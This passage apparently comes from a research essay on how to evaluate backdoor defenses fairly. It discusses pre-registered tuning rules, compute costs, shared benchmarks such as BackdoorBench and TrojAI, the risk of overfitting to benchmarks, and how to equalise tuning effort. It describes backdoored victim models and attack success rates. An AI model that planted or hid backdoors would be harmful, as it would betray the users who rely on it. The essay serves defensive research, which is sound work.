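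A defense team could try its method on two practice attacks, write a rule for setting hyperparameters, publish the rule with a date, and then test other attacks without changing it. For a pruning method, the rule might be to prune until clean accuracy falls by two points. The results would show how well the defense could be expected to work for a user who follows the same rule against an unfamiliar attack.

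### Cost

One objection is that small university groups lack the resources to meet all these standards. Even with 170 days of computing, the study by Abad and colleagues consisted mostly of single runs.

The items differ greatly in how much time and computing they require. Publishing code, the complete training recipe, the amount of clean data and a log of settings takes some working time but almost no computing. Clean twins take a moderate amount of computing. Xu and colleagues needed 118 hours on graphics processors, or about five days, for a table of seven attacks and eight defenses. The amount stays manageable because all eight defenses can use the same twin.

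A joint search over attack and defense settings takes the most compute of any item. Five training recipes, five defense settings and three repeats make 75 runs of the defense on 15 victim models. At an hour and a half per run, roughly the average in the study by Abad and colleagues, this takes more than four and a half days for one defense against one attack. It would be reasonable to ask for this search only on the attack behind a paper's main claim.

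Shared results could also save computation. The nine conferences in the survey published 48 defense papers in 2024. If each paper compared its method with five older ones, together they ran 240 evaluations of old methods, many of them probably of the same few defenses. Abad and colleagues therefore expect a public list of baselines to reduce the total computation that research requires. Somebody would have to maintain the list, however, and its results would be valid only for the victim models the maintainers had used.

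Running other people's code may also become easier. In *ReproBridge* (2026), better-packaged code and instructions raised the success rate of four AI coding agents at reproducing machine learning experiments by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points and cut the cost of using the agents by about a fifth. This saves researchers time setting up old defenses, but does not reduce the computing time needed to run them.

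### Overfitting to a shared benchmark

If every team develops its defense on the same public models, the field can gradually fit its methods to those models even if each team tunes honestly, because the methods that survive will be the ones that suit the benchmark. Arp and colleagues give a similar warning about well-known datasets, whose properties researchers learn over time, and recommend adding newer data.

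Mistakes in a shared benchmark also spread to the papers that use it. BackdoorBench's faulty learning-rate schedule affected 13 defense papers, which would have been very unlikely if each team had trained its own victim models. But the common source made the error traceable, and 13 separate mistakes in private code would probably have gone unnoticed.

The organizers could keep some victim models secret and run submitted defenses on them. This would stop teams from tuning to particular models, but teams could still tune to the way the organizers build models. The best TrojAI detectors struggled with some of the weaker backdoors left out of their test, so a secret test set would need varied training recipes as well as new models.

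Having several benchmarks is another safeguard, because differences between toolkits can reveal problems that no single toolkit shows. Wu and colleagues welcome competition between benchmarks. A sensible minimum for a defense paper would be to test on the shared victim models and a few that the team trained with another recipe. The shared models would make the results comparable with those of other papers, and the additional ones would give some idea of whether the results hold when the training recipe changes.

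### What counts as equal tuning

Abad and colleagues ask for the same tuning effort for every method but don't say how to measure it. Equal effort could mean the same number of trials or the same coverage of each method's settings. Fifteen trials can cover the useful range of Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), which has one setting, but only 12% of the 125 combinations in even a coarse grid over ANP's three main settings. Equal trials therefore favor methods with few settings. That may be fair, since users face the same difficulty, but it doesn't show ANP's best performance.

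Equal computing time favors fast methods instead. In ten hours, a team can try 60 settings of a defense that takes ten minutes, but only five of one that takes two hours. Neither measure counts the earlier experiments from which the inventors of a new defense usually learned which values are worth trying.

Instead of choosing a single tuning budget, a paper could show how results improve with more trials. For each method, researchers would draw random settings from a published range and plot the average result after 1, 5 and 15 trials. At each point, they must select a setting using only clean data, for example by taking the strongest one that keeps the accuracy loss below two points, because selecting the lowest ASR would favor lucky results.
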